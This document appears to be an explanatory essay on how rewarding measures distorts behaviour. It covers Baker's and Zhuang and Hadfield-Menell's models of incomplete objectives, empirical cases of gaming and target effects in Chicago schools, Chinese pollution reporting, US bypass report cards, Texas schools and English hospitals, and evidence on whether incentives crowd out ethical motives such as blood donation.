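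A bonus can still be worthwhile if it makes people work more. If she works T hours in total and the bonus is b, the value to pupils is (T² − b²) ÷ 4. With a bonus of 4, about 46 extra minutes a week would make up for the worse division of her time, and two extra hours would raise the value to 32. The case against bonuses is therefore strongest for people who already work about as hard as they can. Holmström and Milgrom's model is more general, and includes the cost of effort and workers' dislike of risky pay. They used it to explain why many employers pay a fixed salary even when they have a good measure of part of the job.

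In 2002 the economist George Baker offered a way to judge a measure before anyone attaches a reward to it. He compared what each action adds to the goal with what it adds to the measure. Suppose a nurse can clean equipment carefully or talk with patients about their medicines, and an hour of either adds 1 to patients' health. We can write this as (1, 1). A measure that credits only cleaning is (1, 0). If we draw the two as arrows, the angle θ between them is 45 degrees. In the simplest version of the model, where workers don't mind risk and each extra unit of an action costs them more effort than the last, the best possible bonus achieves a share

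cos² θ

of the gain that a perfect measure would allow. For the measure that counts only cleaning, this is 50%. A measure that gives cleaning three points and talking one achieves 80%. A measure of speed that rewards cleaning but penalises talking by the same amount achieves nothing, and the best bonus to attach to it is zero.

Baker's result explains why a measure's correlation with the goal can be a poor guide to whether to reward it. The number of people an employment office places in jobs may rise and fall with its clients' welfare mostly because both depend on the economy. That correlation doesn't show whether the things staff can do to raise the number, such as steering people into short-term jobs, are good for the clients. Conversely, rewarding a measure can encourage the right actions even if the measure is so noisy that it barely correlates with the goal, although workers who dislike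 risk will want higher pay in return.

### Leaving something out

The teacher's bonus did harm because it left out curiosity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that leave out something people value. They write about a robot and its owner, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the optimiser being a machine. People value several things, and the optimiser's objective mentions only some of them. The theorem makes these assumptions:

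- People always want more of everything they value, and the objective always rises with each thing that it mentions.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted thing can fall very low before it reaches a minimum.
- The optimiser continues until its objective is as high as it can get.

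Under these conditions, the optimiser will eventually push welfare below any given level, whatever route it takes, provided the omitted thing can fall low enough. The omitted things don't count towards the objective, so the optimiser can always gain by giving up a little more of them. This is worth it to people at first, but they usually care less about each further gain in what the objective mentions and more about each further loss of what it omits.

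Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the process with a platform that recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective because these are easier to measure. Suppose no score can fall below zero and the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

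| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Platform's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective works well for the first half of the process, so a regulator who examined the platform halfway through would find that it had made people better off, and might reasonably advise it to continue. The final loss is modest only because the scores cannot fall below zero. Harassment or addiction might make well-being strongly negative, and the loss could then be far greater.

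The theorem makes more precise a point that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made about contracts, that gaps in a reward are normal and can be harmful. Its last assumption fits real institutions least well, because they optimise loosely and may stop long before they have optimised fully. The assumption about omitted things can also fail, for example where a law sets a minimum standard for safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can gain from an incomplete objective if the optimiser leaves the omitted things untouched, or if it wastes nothing and people revise the objective often enough. So the theorem is better evidence against leaving an incomplete objective unrevised than against using one at all.

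### Does competition make the problem general?

A platform could stop midway if it had no rivals, but a rival that goes a little further will earn more and may eventually replace it. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, argues that competition makes the problem general, so any measure that a society uses to run a competition becomes a target for the competitors. His examples include scientists who compete on publications and hospitals that compete on patient numbers.

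Braganza tests the idea with a computer simulation. Each competitor has some talent, chooses how hard to work, and follows a practice that serves the measure, the goal or a mixture of both. The competitors care about the goal as well as about survival. At every step, newcomers with practices similar to the winners' replace some of the lowest scorers. In the fiercest competitions, only the top 10% are safe. Practices that raise scores therefore spread even if nobody decides to game the system. For example, even if a laboratory that runs small, quick studies believes in its methods, it will publish more than a careful rival and train more of the next generation.

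Like Baker, Braganza represents the quality of a measure by the cosine of an angle. Competitors who pursue only the measure still do some good if the angle is less than 90 degrees, and do harm if it is more. The simulated competitions settle at a level of corruption that is less than total, despite the word "inevitable" in his title. That level depends on how much the measure captures about the goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well. The intensity of the competition mainly affects the pressure towards corruption. In the model, competition also favours talent and makes people work harder, and effort is greatest when competition is moderate.

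John, Braganza and colleagues extend the claim well beyond human institutions. They use "proxy failure" for any divergence, even a partial one, between a measure and its goal. They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when somebody or something rewards or selects on the basis of the measure, and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the measure that do not serve the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it. For instance, the brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of value, and addictive drugs raise dopamine without providing anything of value.

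They doubt that an institution can avoid the problem by abandoning measures and pursuing its goal directly. Hanoi's officials could not count living rats, and even with a perfect count they would not have known which residents to pay. Nobody can foresee every way people might respond, either. An institution that has to choose between candidates also needs some way to rank them, and a ranking is in effect a single measure, even if it comes from an expert's judgement. This last point is less convincing, because an institution can often act on an incomplete ranking.

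*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries. In one of them, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) objects that the account is not fully general. He thinks that proxy failure is a feature of every system that adapts to feedback, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly we look at the system. The rat bounty failed for the officials, for example, but it gave some residents an income. This is a useful reminder to say whose goal a measure is failing, but it doesn't help the officials much, because they had a definite goal that the bounty did not achieve.

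Other commentators put more weight on whether the people being rewarded share the goal. If Hanoi's residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did, counting tails might have worked reasonably well. Kurth-Nelson and three co-authors (2024) argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits proxy failure. A trick that works for one competitor may spread less easily if the others work in very different ways. However, winners' practices replace losers' practices in Braganza's simulation, so competition on a single measure may itself reduce that diversity.

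John and colleagues accept that measures under pressure to fail don't always do so. Marks can rise for everyone and still show which pupils did best. They also admit that their central hypothesis, that complexity makes a measure and its goal more likely to diverge, still needs rigorous testing. Their most useful suggestion for institutions is that a measure will diverge less from its goal when whoever sets the reward is also under pressure. A firm that pays bonuses for worthless sales loses money and must change the scheme or risk bankruptcy, but a ministry that pays for worthless test results may face no such pressure and can carry on for years.

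## What happened when schools, hospitals and governments rewarded measures?

Cheating and real improvement can both raise a rewarded number, so the number alone can't show whether a target worked. To tell them apart, researchers need a second record that staff had no reason to distort, such as a repeat test, a register of deaths or former pupils' earnings. Economists have found such records for schools, hospitals and city governments in the United States, England and China. Some reveal false figures or harm to patients, and others show that targets saved lives or helped weak pupils get to college.

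### Who records the number

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach consequences to a multiple-choice exam that parents and teachers had until then used mainly to see how each child was doing. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If it didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in three grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff collected the answer sheets and erased stray marks before handing them in, so they had a chance to change answers.

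Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating in exam records from 1993 to 2000, which covered more than 40,000 classes. They looked for two warning signs. One was a large improvement followed by a poor result the next year, since pupils keep what they have learned but not what a teacher filled in for them. They measured this with

g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

where g₁ is the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and g₂ is the same pupils' rank the year after. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.10 scores about 1.71, while one that ranks in the middle both times scores 0.5. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

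In most classes the two signs are only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, far more than expected also had the rise and fall in scores. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating by teachers or administrators, and estimate that such cheating happened in 4–5% of classes each year.

In 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes they suspected most had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average, but their gain as measured by the retest was only 12.6. Classes with large gains and normal answers had gained 20.6 points on the exam and 21.1 on the retest. The method therefore seems good at telling cheats from excellent teachers, but it misses a lot of cheating. When they altered six answers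 for half the pupils in a class, the method flagged the class less than 60% of the time.

After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in low-scoring classes but not in others, whose schools faced little threat. In a class well below average, the two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. This was a strong response to a mild threat, since the city closed no elementary schools on probation in those years. Practical obstacles also reduced cheating. It was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a cheat would have needed two sets of answers.

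The study measures cheating rather than learning, so it can't show whether Chicago's pupils gained or lost overall. Jacob and Levitt cite earlier research suggesting that such policies can raise achievement, and they think safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. Their results support taking the answer sheets away from school staff more than they support abolishing the exam.

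Chinese city governments had a similar opportunity on a larger scale, because they reported their own progress towards air pollution targets that the central government set and rewarded (VoxDev, *Technology as a tool for governance*, 2020). China introduced an automatic monitoring programme in 2014 (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). Greenstone, He and colleagues (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, 2022) compared the reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, just before and just after each city switched. The air was unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden jump would point to a change in reporting.

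Reported pollution rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic monitors and stayed there. If the automatic monitors were right, the earlier figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues also found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, so the figures were least reliable where people most needed them. People searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had led some people to take too few precautions.

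The jump shows how much officials under-reported, but not whether the targets made the air cleaner. A city could have cut its pollution by a third and still under-reported the rest.

### Which cases count

Even a number that is hard to falsify can mislead if staff choose which cases go into it. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" listing the death rates of hospitals and individual surgeons for coronary bypass surgery. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons learn things from examining a patient that aren't recorded in any database.

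In a made-up example, a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk, and the risk adjustment doesn't distinguish between the two groups. If the surgeon operates on all 100, 2.8 will die on average, a rate of 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the death rate among patients operated on falls to 1%. But if a quarter of those 20 then die because they weren't operated on, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.8.

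Early studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care, but they followed only patients who had surgery. Report cards can affect who has surgery, and these studies would have missed the people surgeons turned away. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, instead followed about 1.8 million elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had a bypass. Report cards are unlikely to affect who has a heart attack. The economists compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

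They measured how ill patients were by the hospital care each had needed in the previous year. By this standard, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on healthier people. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. One version of the analysis found a rise of 0.8 percentage points among these sicker patients, and the other found no clear change.

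Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that, because of the report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably treated them better. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the benefits "at least in the short run". Their data end four years after New York's first report card and two years after Pennsylvania's, which may be too soon to see surgeons and hospitals improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) describes later work by Chen and Meinecke, who also found that publishing results led to patient selection and better care.

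A school rating system in Texas helped some pupils and harmed others. In the 1990s the state rated each high school by the share of its pupils who passed tenth-grade exams, taken at about age 16. The rating depended on the worst result in any subject for any sizeable group, such as Hispanic or poor pupils. In 1995 a school needed a pass rate of 25% to avoid being rated "Low-Performing", and the state raised this minimum by five percentage points a year until it reached 50%. A higher rating, "Recognized", required 70% at first and 80% later. Newspapers printed the ratings, and principals could lose their jobs over a low one.

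Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed nearly 890,000 pupils from ninth grade into college and work. The standard schools had to meet kept rising, so a school could be safe one year and at risk of missing it the next, even with similar pupils. This let the researchers compare year groups within the same school that faced different degrees of pressure. Nearly all the clear effects were on pupils who had already failed an exam in eighth grade.

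| Effect on pupils who had failed an earlier exam | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the maths exam on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Entering special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

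The last row probably explains the others. Pupils in special education could take the exam, but their scores didn't count towards the rating. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, about 90 of whom had failed eighth-grade maths. The school couldn't reclassify that many, so it had to teach them, and they went on to complete more maths courses. A typical school close to "Recognized" had 114 pupils in a year group, fewer than 20 of whom had failed. Moving a few of them into special education could lift the rating, but those pupils no longer had to pass the exam to graduate and may have ended up in easier courses.

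Deming and colleagues found that the harm disappeared once they accounted for special education. They call this suggestive, since schools may have treated the same pupils differently in other ways too. They also compared schools under more and less pressure within one system, so their results can't show whether Texas would have done better without ratings. The state's headline figures can't show this either. The pass rate in eighth-grade maths rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, but an analysis of the exams found that they had become easier during much of that time.

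### What goes unmeasured

English hospitals offer some of the best evidence on how targets affect work that they don't cover. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS). The ratings depended mostly on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times. Managers of organisations with poor ratings faced public shaming and sometimes dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

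Reported waiting times fell quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on a waiting list in England had been waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Ambulance services help separate the effect of the target from the effect of the reward. From 1996 they had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only about 40%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, note that the target applied across the UK, but only England included it in a ranking. In the first year after England did so, even its worst service reported nearly 70%.

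Some of that improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some emergency departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey recalled leaving within that time.

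The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The models of divided effort predict this kind of neglect, since new and returning patients needed the same doctors' time.

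Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) nevertheless answered no, arguing that targets had brought real improvements in care.

Data on deaths later supported that view more strongly, at least for emergency departments. From the end of 2004, these departments had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours. The government later lowered the target to 95%. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

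Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had no usable data from before the four-hour target, so they looked for signs of its effect in the hospitals' records. Many more patients left just before four hours than just after. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers leaving before three hours or after about six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate when the patients in between would have left without the target. They used the same method to estimate what death rates would have been.

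The deadline shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past it. Among patients who left between three and four hours, deaths within 30 days were about 0.4 percentage points lower than the curve predicted, a fall of 14%. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital wards. These extra admissions involved little further treatment, which suggests that doctors made them to meet the deadline. Costs rose by about 5%. Even if the target delayed each death by only a year, each year of life gained cost about $43,000, which is low by American standards and near the top of the range that British health officials accept.

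The result assumes that the deadline did not affect patients outside the range and that staff did not pick out healthier patients to hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested both assumptions in several ways. The hurried patients were about the same age as the others and had slightly worse medical histories, so the estimate would tend to understate the fall in deaths. False waiting times are also unlikely to explain the fall, because the deaths come from official mortality statistics, which would not change if staff wrote 3:59 instead of 4:05 on a form.

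Shorter waits seem to be the reason fewer people died. Waits and deaths both fell more among patients with more serious diagnoses, although the target did not make doctors any more likely to admit them than others. This comparison doesn't prove cause, according to a summary of the study on VoxEU. Another study, of more than 5 million English patients, also associated longer waits with more deaths, though it doesn't prove cause either. According to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased*, it found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after they arrived.

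The quickest way to meet the target in the emergency departments was partly wasteful, but it also got sick people treated sooner. At the eye hospital, the quickest way was to neglect people whose sight depended on their next appointment. The emergency study followed only emergency patients, so it could have missed similar harm to other patients. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals had cancelled planned operations while inspectors were measuring emergency waits.

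### When did targets help?

The cases differ in who recorded the number, how easily staff could exclude people, what the measure left out and how much was at stake.

| Case | Who recorded the number | Could staff exclude people? | What the measure left out | Reward or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago exams | School staff handled answer sheets | To some extent | Untested skills | Probation, possible closure | Cheating in 4–5% of classes; effect on learning unknown |
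| Chinese air pollution | City governments, then automatic monitors | Not studied | Other kinds of pollution | Central government rewards | Large under-reporting; effect on air unknown |
| Texas, "Low-Performing" | Schools gave state exams | With difficulty | Untested skills | Bad publicity, possible dismissals | More college and higher pay for weak pupils |
| Texas, "Recognized" | Schools gave state exams | Easily | Pupils in special education | Prestige, small bonuses | Less college and lower pay for weak pupils |
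| Bypass report cards | State agencies published deaths | Easily | Patients without surgery | Reputation | Worse health for sicker patients, at first |
| English eye hospital | Hospital staff | Yes, returning patients | Follow-up care | Star rating | At least 25 patients lost their sight |
| English emergency departments | Hospital staff | With difficulty | Quality of treatment | Fines, dismissals | Fewer deaths, higher costs |

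How easily staff could leave people out of a measure best explains whether those people were harmed. The best evidence comes from Texas, where the effect on weak pupils was opposite in two groups of schools that took the same exam in the same years. Deming and colleagues also found more harm where fewer pupils had previously failed, which is where excluding weak pupils would have worked best. But the two groups of schools also differed in their pupils' backgrounds and in their incentives, since one was trying to escape a penalty and the other to win an honour.

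Knowing who records a number seems to be more useful for predicting whether the number will be accurate than whether the target will do good. English hospitals timed their own patients, sometimes dishonestly, but patients still benefited. Independent recording is still worth having, because without it nobody can tell whether a target works or only appears to.

The size of the reward explains the least across these cases. Surgeons turned patients away even when only their reputations were at stake, while large fines for emergency departments coincided with fewer deaths. Within Chicago, however, stronger incentives did increase cheating. A larger reward probably strengthens whatever response is easiest, whether that response does good or harm.

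### Are these cases typical?

Seven cases from three countries can't establish a general rule, particularly when they differ in at least four ways at once, because many different rules would fit them. Nobody assigned these targets at random, so each study depends on assumptions about what would have happened without them. Good experimental evidence on public service policies is typically scarce, according to a case study of Bevan's research by the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. The cases do show that rewarding a measure doesn't always spoil it and that a rising number doesn't prove success.

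It is also hard to know whether published cases make targets look worse than they are. Scandals attract attention, and a paper about teachers changing answers is more memorable than one about an honest school. But people hide gaming, and their superiors may prefer not to look for it. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet officials knowingly tolerated false reports from the factories they supervised, because both were judged by the same numbers. In England, evidence of gaming emerged haphazardly from particular inquiries and anecdotes. Chicago's figure of 4–5% is probably too low, since the method misses moderate cheating.

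These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger. The share of published cases that went wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often targets fail. Even within the English health service, the share of organisations that inquiries found to be gaming ranged from 7% to 33%. To estimate the overall failure rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of targets, including ones nobody has complained about, and check each against a record that the managers subject to the target don't control.

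## Do incentives weaken the ethical values they are meant to serve?

The model of a teacher dividing her effort assumes that a bonus changes how she spends her time but not how much she cares about her pupils. But some economists and philosophers think that paying for good conduct, or fining bad conduct, can weaken the moral and civic motives people already have, an effect economists call crowding out. If the effect is strong enough, an institution that starts paying for good conduct could get less of it than before.

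### The debate about blood

Richard Titmuss, a British researcher on social policy, made the best-known case for crowding out in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), which compared how Britain and the United States collected blood. *Blood and Thunder*, a 1971 review by the economist Robert Solow, summarises the book's figures. British donors received only a cup of tea. In the United States in the mid-1960s, about a third of blood came from paid donors, a little over half from people replacing blood already used or insuring themselves against future need, and only about a tenth from unpaid volunteers like those in Britain.

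The American system seemed to work much worse. It wasted at least 10% of its blood, against 1–2% in England and Wales. In some reports, 3.6% of American transfusion patients later developed hepatitis, while the figure was no higher than 1% in any British study. Titmuss blamed commerce, arguing that people lose the impulse to give blood once they know that others sell it.

Solow agreed that paid donors spread hepatitis. Doctors had no practical test for it, and donors who needed the money had a reason to hide their medical history. But he found the rest of Titmuss's explanation far-fetched. Britain and the United States differed in many other ways, including the National Health Service. Seattle wasted less than 2% of its blood, although it apparently had commercial blood banks. Solow also suspected that Titmuss had reversed cause and effect, and that Americans had begun buying blood because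 too few people gave it.

Kenneth Arrow, who proved the theorem about combining rankings, reviewed the book in 1972. He could not see why letting some people sell blood would stop others from giving it, since they were as free to give as before. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can you pay people to do the right thing?*, he called the matter "really an empirical question" and was far from persuaded. The question was still open when the United States reorganised its blood system around volunteers, a change that Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, credits the book with prompting.

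Solow was equally critical of economists who assumed that doctors would waste blood unless they had to pay for it. He wrote that "economic reasoning applies only where economic motives predominate".

### How a payment could backfire

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

motivation = v − k + b

where v is the strength of someone's moral reasons to act, b is the payment, and k is the part of v that the payment destroys. Suppose v is worth £10 to a volunteer and any payment at all destroys £4 of it. A payment of £3 reduces her motivation to £9, so she does less. A payment of £6 raises it to £12, so she does more, even though her moral reasons are just as much weaker as they were with the smaller payment. A rise in good conduct therefore doesn't show that values are intact.

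*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which people offered a small bonus did worse than people offered none. All participants received 60 Israeli shekels for attempting 50 questions from an IQ test. Three groups were offered an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and a fourth was told nothing about extra money. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worst.

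Incentives may weaken ethical values because of what people infer from a payment or penalty. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles describes how Boston's fire commissioner noticed in 2001 that firefighters often called in sick on Mondays and Fridays, and replaced their unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit. The number who called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day then rose to ten times the previous year's. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year their sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Bowles thinks the new rules insulted the firefighters by treating them as cheats. He adds that incentives can backfire by making people feel controlled.

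The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed in 2006 that a payment can spoil the good impression an act makes. Suppose the only blood donors in a town are 40 generous people. The clinic starts offering a £5 voucher, which attracts another 20 people who only want the voucher. A neighbour who sees someone donating can now be only two-thirds sure that the donor is generous. If a solid reputation for generosity was worth £30 to a donor, the weaker one may be worth about £20, and the £5 voucher doesn't make up the difference. The problem should disappear if nobody can see who donates.

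In both accounts, people's underlying values stay the same. The firefighters may have cared about the public as much as ever while resenting their boss. A payment might also change what people want, which would be more serious because the damage could outlast the payment. Bowles cites an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children under two readily helped an adult to reach an object. After the adult rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often.

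Bowles's main argument is that rules designed as if everyone were selfish may make people more selfish than they would otherwise be. Lawmakers have long heard advice to design rules this way, and Bowles traces that advice to Machiavelli.

### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini ran the most famous test of these ideas in 1998, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay if a parent was late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The centres cancelled it 12 weeks later.

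| Average late collections per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and cancelling it did not bring lateness back down. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and conclude that their data can't refute either. The first, which many writers treat as proven, is that the fine destroyed parents' sense of obligation by turning lateness into something they could buy. The second involves no change in values. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested that a small charge was the worst that would happen, and parents still knew this after the centres cancelled the fine.

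*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the first study with individual records for each family. The economist Ariel Rubinstein had permission to phone the managers to verify it. Lateness again rose under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. It rose most among families who had often been late before. Online surveys that describe the situation have not reproduced the result, since respondents say a fine would make them more punctual.

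A French town got the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines Asnières-sur-Seine, which started fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. Late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and told them how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases.

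These features would help under either explanation of the Haifa result. Consultation may have preserved parents' sense of obligation, while the threat of exclusion meant they knew they could face worse than a fine. The town changed everything at once and had no comparison group, so it is unclear which feature mattered.

### Rewards for donors

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and then whether they would accept it with compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 people, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The size of the offer made no difference, which suggests that the mention of money itself put people off. However, these were survey answers, and nobody received any money.

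Real rewards mostly do not have the same effect in blood donation, where researchers have tested the question best. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, used records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. The share of would-be donors whom staff turned away as ineligible did not rise. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive with no reward, so a blood bank that looked only at its own drives would overestimate the benefit.

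IZA's *Economic incentives increase blood donations without negative consequences* summarises a review by the same three economists, in which 18 of 19 rewards increased blood donations and the other, a free cholesterol test, had no effect. A paid day off work raised annual donations in Italy by 40%, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. Macis explains that earlier evidence against rewards came from uncontrolled studies and hypothetical survey questions.

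Review findings differ. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating kidney donors, cites a review by Niza and colleagues that found no effect of incentives on the likelihood of giving blood. This result does not show that incentives reduce donation.

More donations could hide weaker motives, as the formula showed, so it helps to know what people do after the reward ends. *Time for Blood* (Lacetera and Macis, 2012) found that donors who lost their right to paid leave still gave more often than they had before they qualified for it. This is evidence against a lasting loss of goodwill, although the donors may simply have formed a habit. *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, found that donations dipped briefly after a reward ended, partly because people had changed when they gave. People who received a surprise reward were less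 likely to donate later than people who received nothing, so some crowding out probably occurred.

The blood studies refute the claim that rewards generally reduce donations. They are a weaker test of Titmuss's larger fear, because they mostly tested modest rewards, such as T-shirts and coupons, in systems that still relied on people's wish to help. A large cash market that lasted for decades might affect a society's attitude to giving in ways these trials couldn't detect.

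### When does crowding out occur?

The World Economic Forum's article, which draws on Bowles's work, counts more than 40 laboratory and field experiments that found crowding out. The count excludes experiments that looked for the effect and didn't find it, so it can't show how common crowding out is.

The size of the incentive explains some of the difference between cases. The Haifa fine and the payment of 0.1 shekels were both tiny, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. Large incentives can still weaken other motives without anyone noticing, because they usually raise output. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* (2017) compared the same paid workers under different conditions and found crowding out under strong incentives, although a minority of the workers reported feeling more motivated.

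How an institution presents an incentive seems to matter too. Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, after a long public debate and a campaign about litter, and use of the bags fell by 94% within two weeks. The World Economic Forum's article contrasts this with Haifa, where parents saw only a notice on a board. The contrast is suggestive, but bringing a bag to a shop is also easier than leaving work early. A better test would be to introduce the same charge in similar places and explain it in only some of them.

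### Does competition drive out ethical conduct?

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) show that, under certain conditions, competition does not make ethical conduct unaffordable. Suppliers sometimes imply that it does when they excuse bad conduct by saying that if they refuse, someone else will do it.

A supplier in their model chooses a price p and a level of ethical conduct a. Customers respond to a net price, P = p + φ(a), where φ is what the ethical conduct costs them, or what it is worth to them if φ is negative. In a simple version, the supplier maximises

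(P − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)) × D(P)

where c is the cost of serving a customer, W is the effect on society, α is how much the supplier cares about that effect, and D is the number of customers. More competition changes D. But at any given net price, the best choice of a is the one that maximises αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a), and D doesn't appear in that expression.

Suppose patients would pay $6 more to see a doctor who prescribes opioids they don't need, and the doctor would feel the harm to each patient as a loss of $10. The doctor can keep the same patients by refusing to prescribe the drugs and charging $6 less. This avoids the $10 loss, so it is worthwhile however many rivals there are. A doctor who felt the harm as a loss of only $4 would prescribe the drugs even with few rivals. Competition makes it more tempting to win patients, but it also lowers fees, so each patient brings in less money.

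The result changes if an insurer or government fixes the fee. Suppose the doctor earns $30 per patient and has 100 patients. With few rivals, refusing to prescribe loses 10 patients and leaves $2,700. Prescribing keeps all 100, but the doctor then values each at only $20, or $2,000 in total, and so refuses. If stronger competition means that refusing loses 50 patients, refusing leaves only $1,500 and the doctor prescribes. An earlier version of the paper, *Incentives and Ethics* (2019), predicts that a higher fixed fee also makes such conduct more likely.

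When prices are fixed, the effect of competition depends on what customers want. If they prefer ethical suppliers, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do, more competition improves conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole also accept that strong competition can lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical firms, which have no profit left to give up.

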